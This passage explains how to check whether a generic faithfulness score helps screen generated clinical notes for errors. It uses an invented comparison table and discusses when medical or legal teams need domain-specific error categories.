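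**A generic score can screen** outputs if the ones it flags contain more errors than a random sample does. This is easy to test. Suppose a clinic's doctors read the 200 notes with the worst faithfulness scores and 200 notes chosen at random:

| Kind of error | Notes with the error, worst scores | Notes with the error, random |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 48 | 12 |
| Illness attributed to the wrong person | 9 | 3 |
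| Missing allergy | 4 | 4 |

In this invented example, the score makes unsupported additions four times as easy to find, but it doesn't help find missing allergies. The clinic should use the score for unsupported additions and look for missing allergies another way, for instance by searching for records that list an allergy. It should also keep reading randomly chosen notes for errors that nobody has thought of.

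A team needs domain categories when errors differ greatly in harm, when they need different repairs, or when the team has to report how often a particular error occurs. It also needs them when a generic score is wrong for reasons specific to the field. For example, the strict judge rejected reasonable inferences in SOAP notes, and a citation check could pass a real court rule with the wrong deadline for the case. At least one of these conditions usually applies in medicine and law.

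A team that isn't sure whether it needs domain categories can start by reading 100 random outputs. If nearly all the errors are of one harmless kind and the generic score already catches them, the team can put off writing a codebook until something changes.
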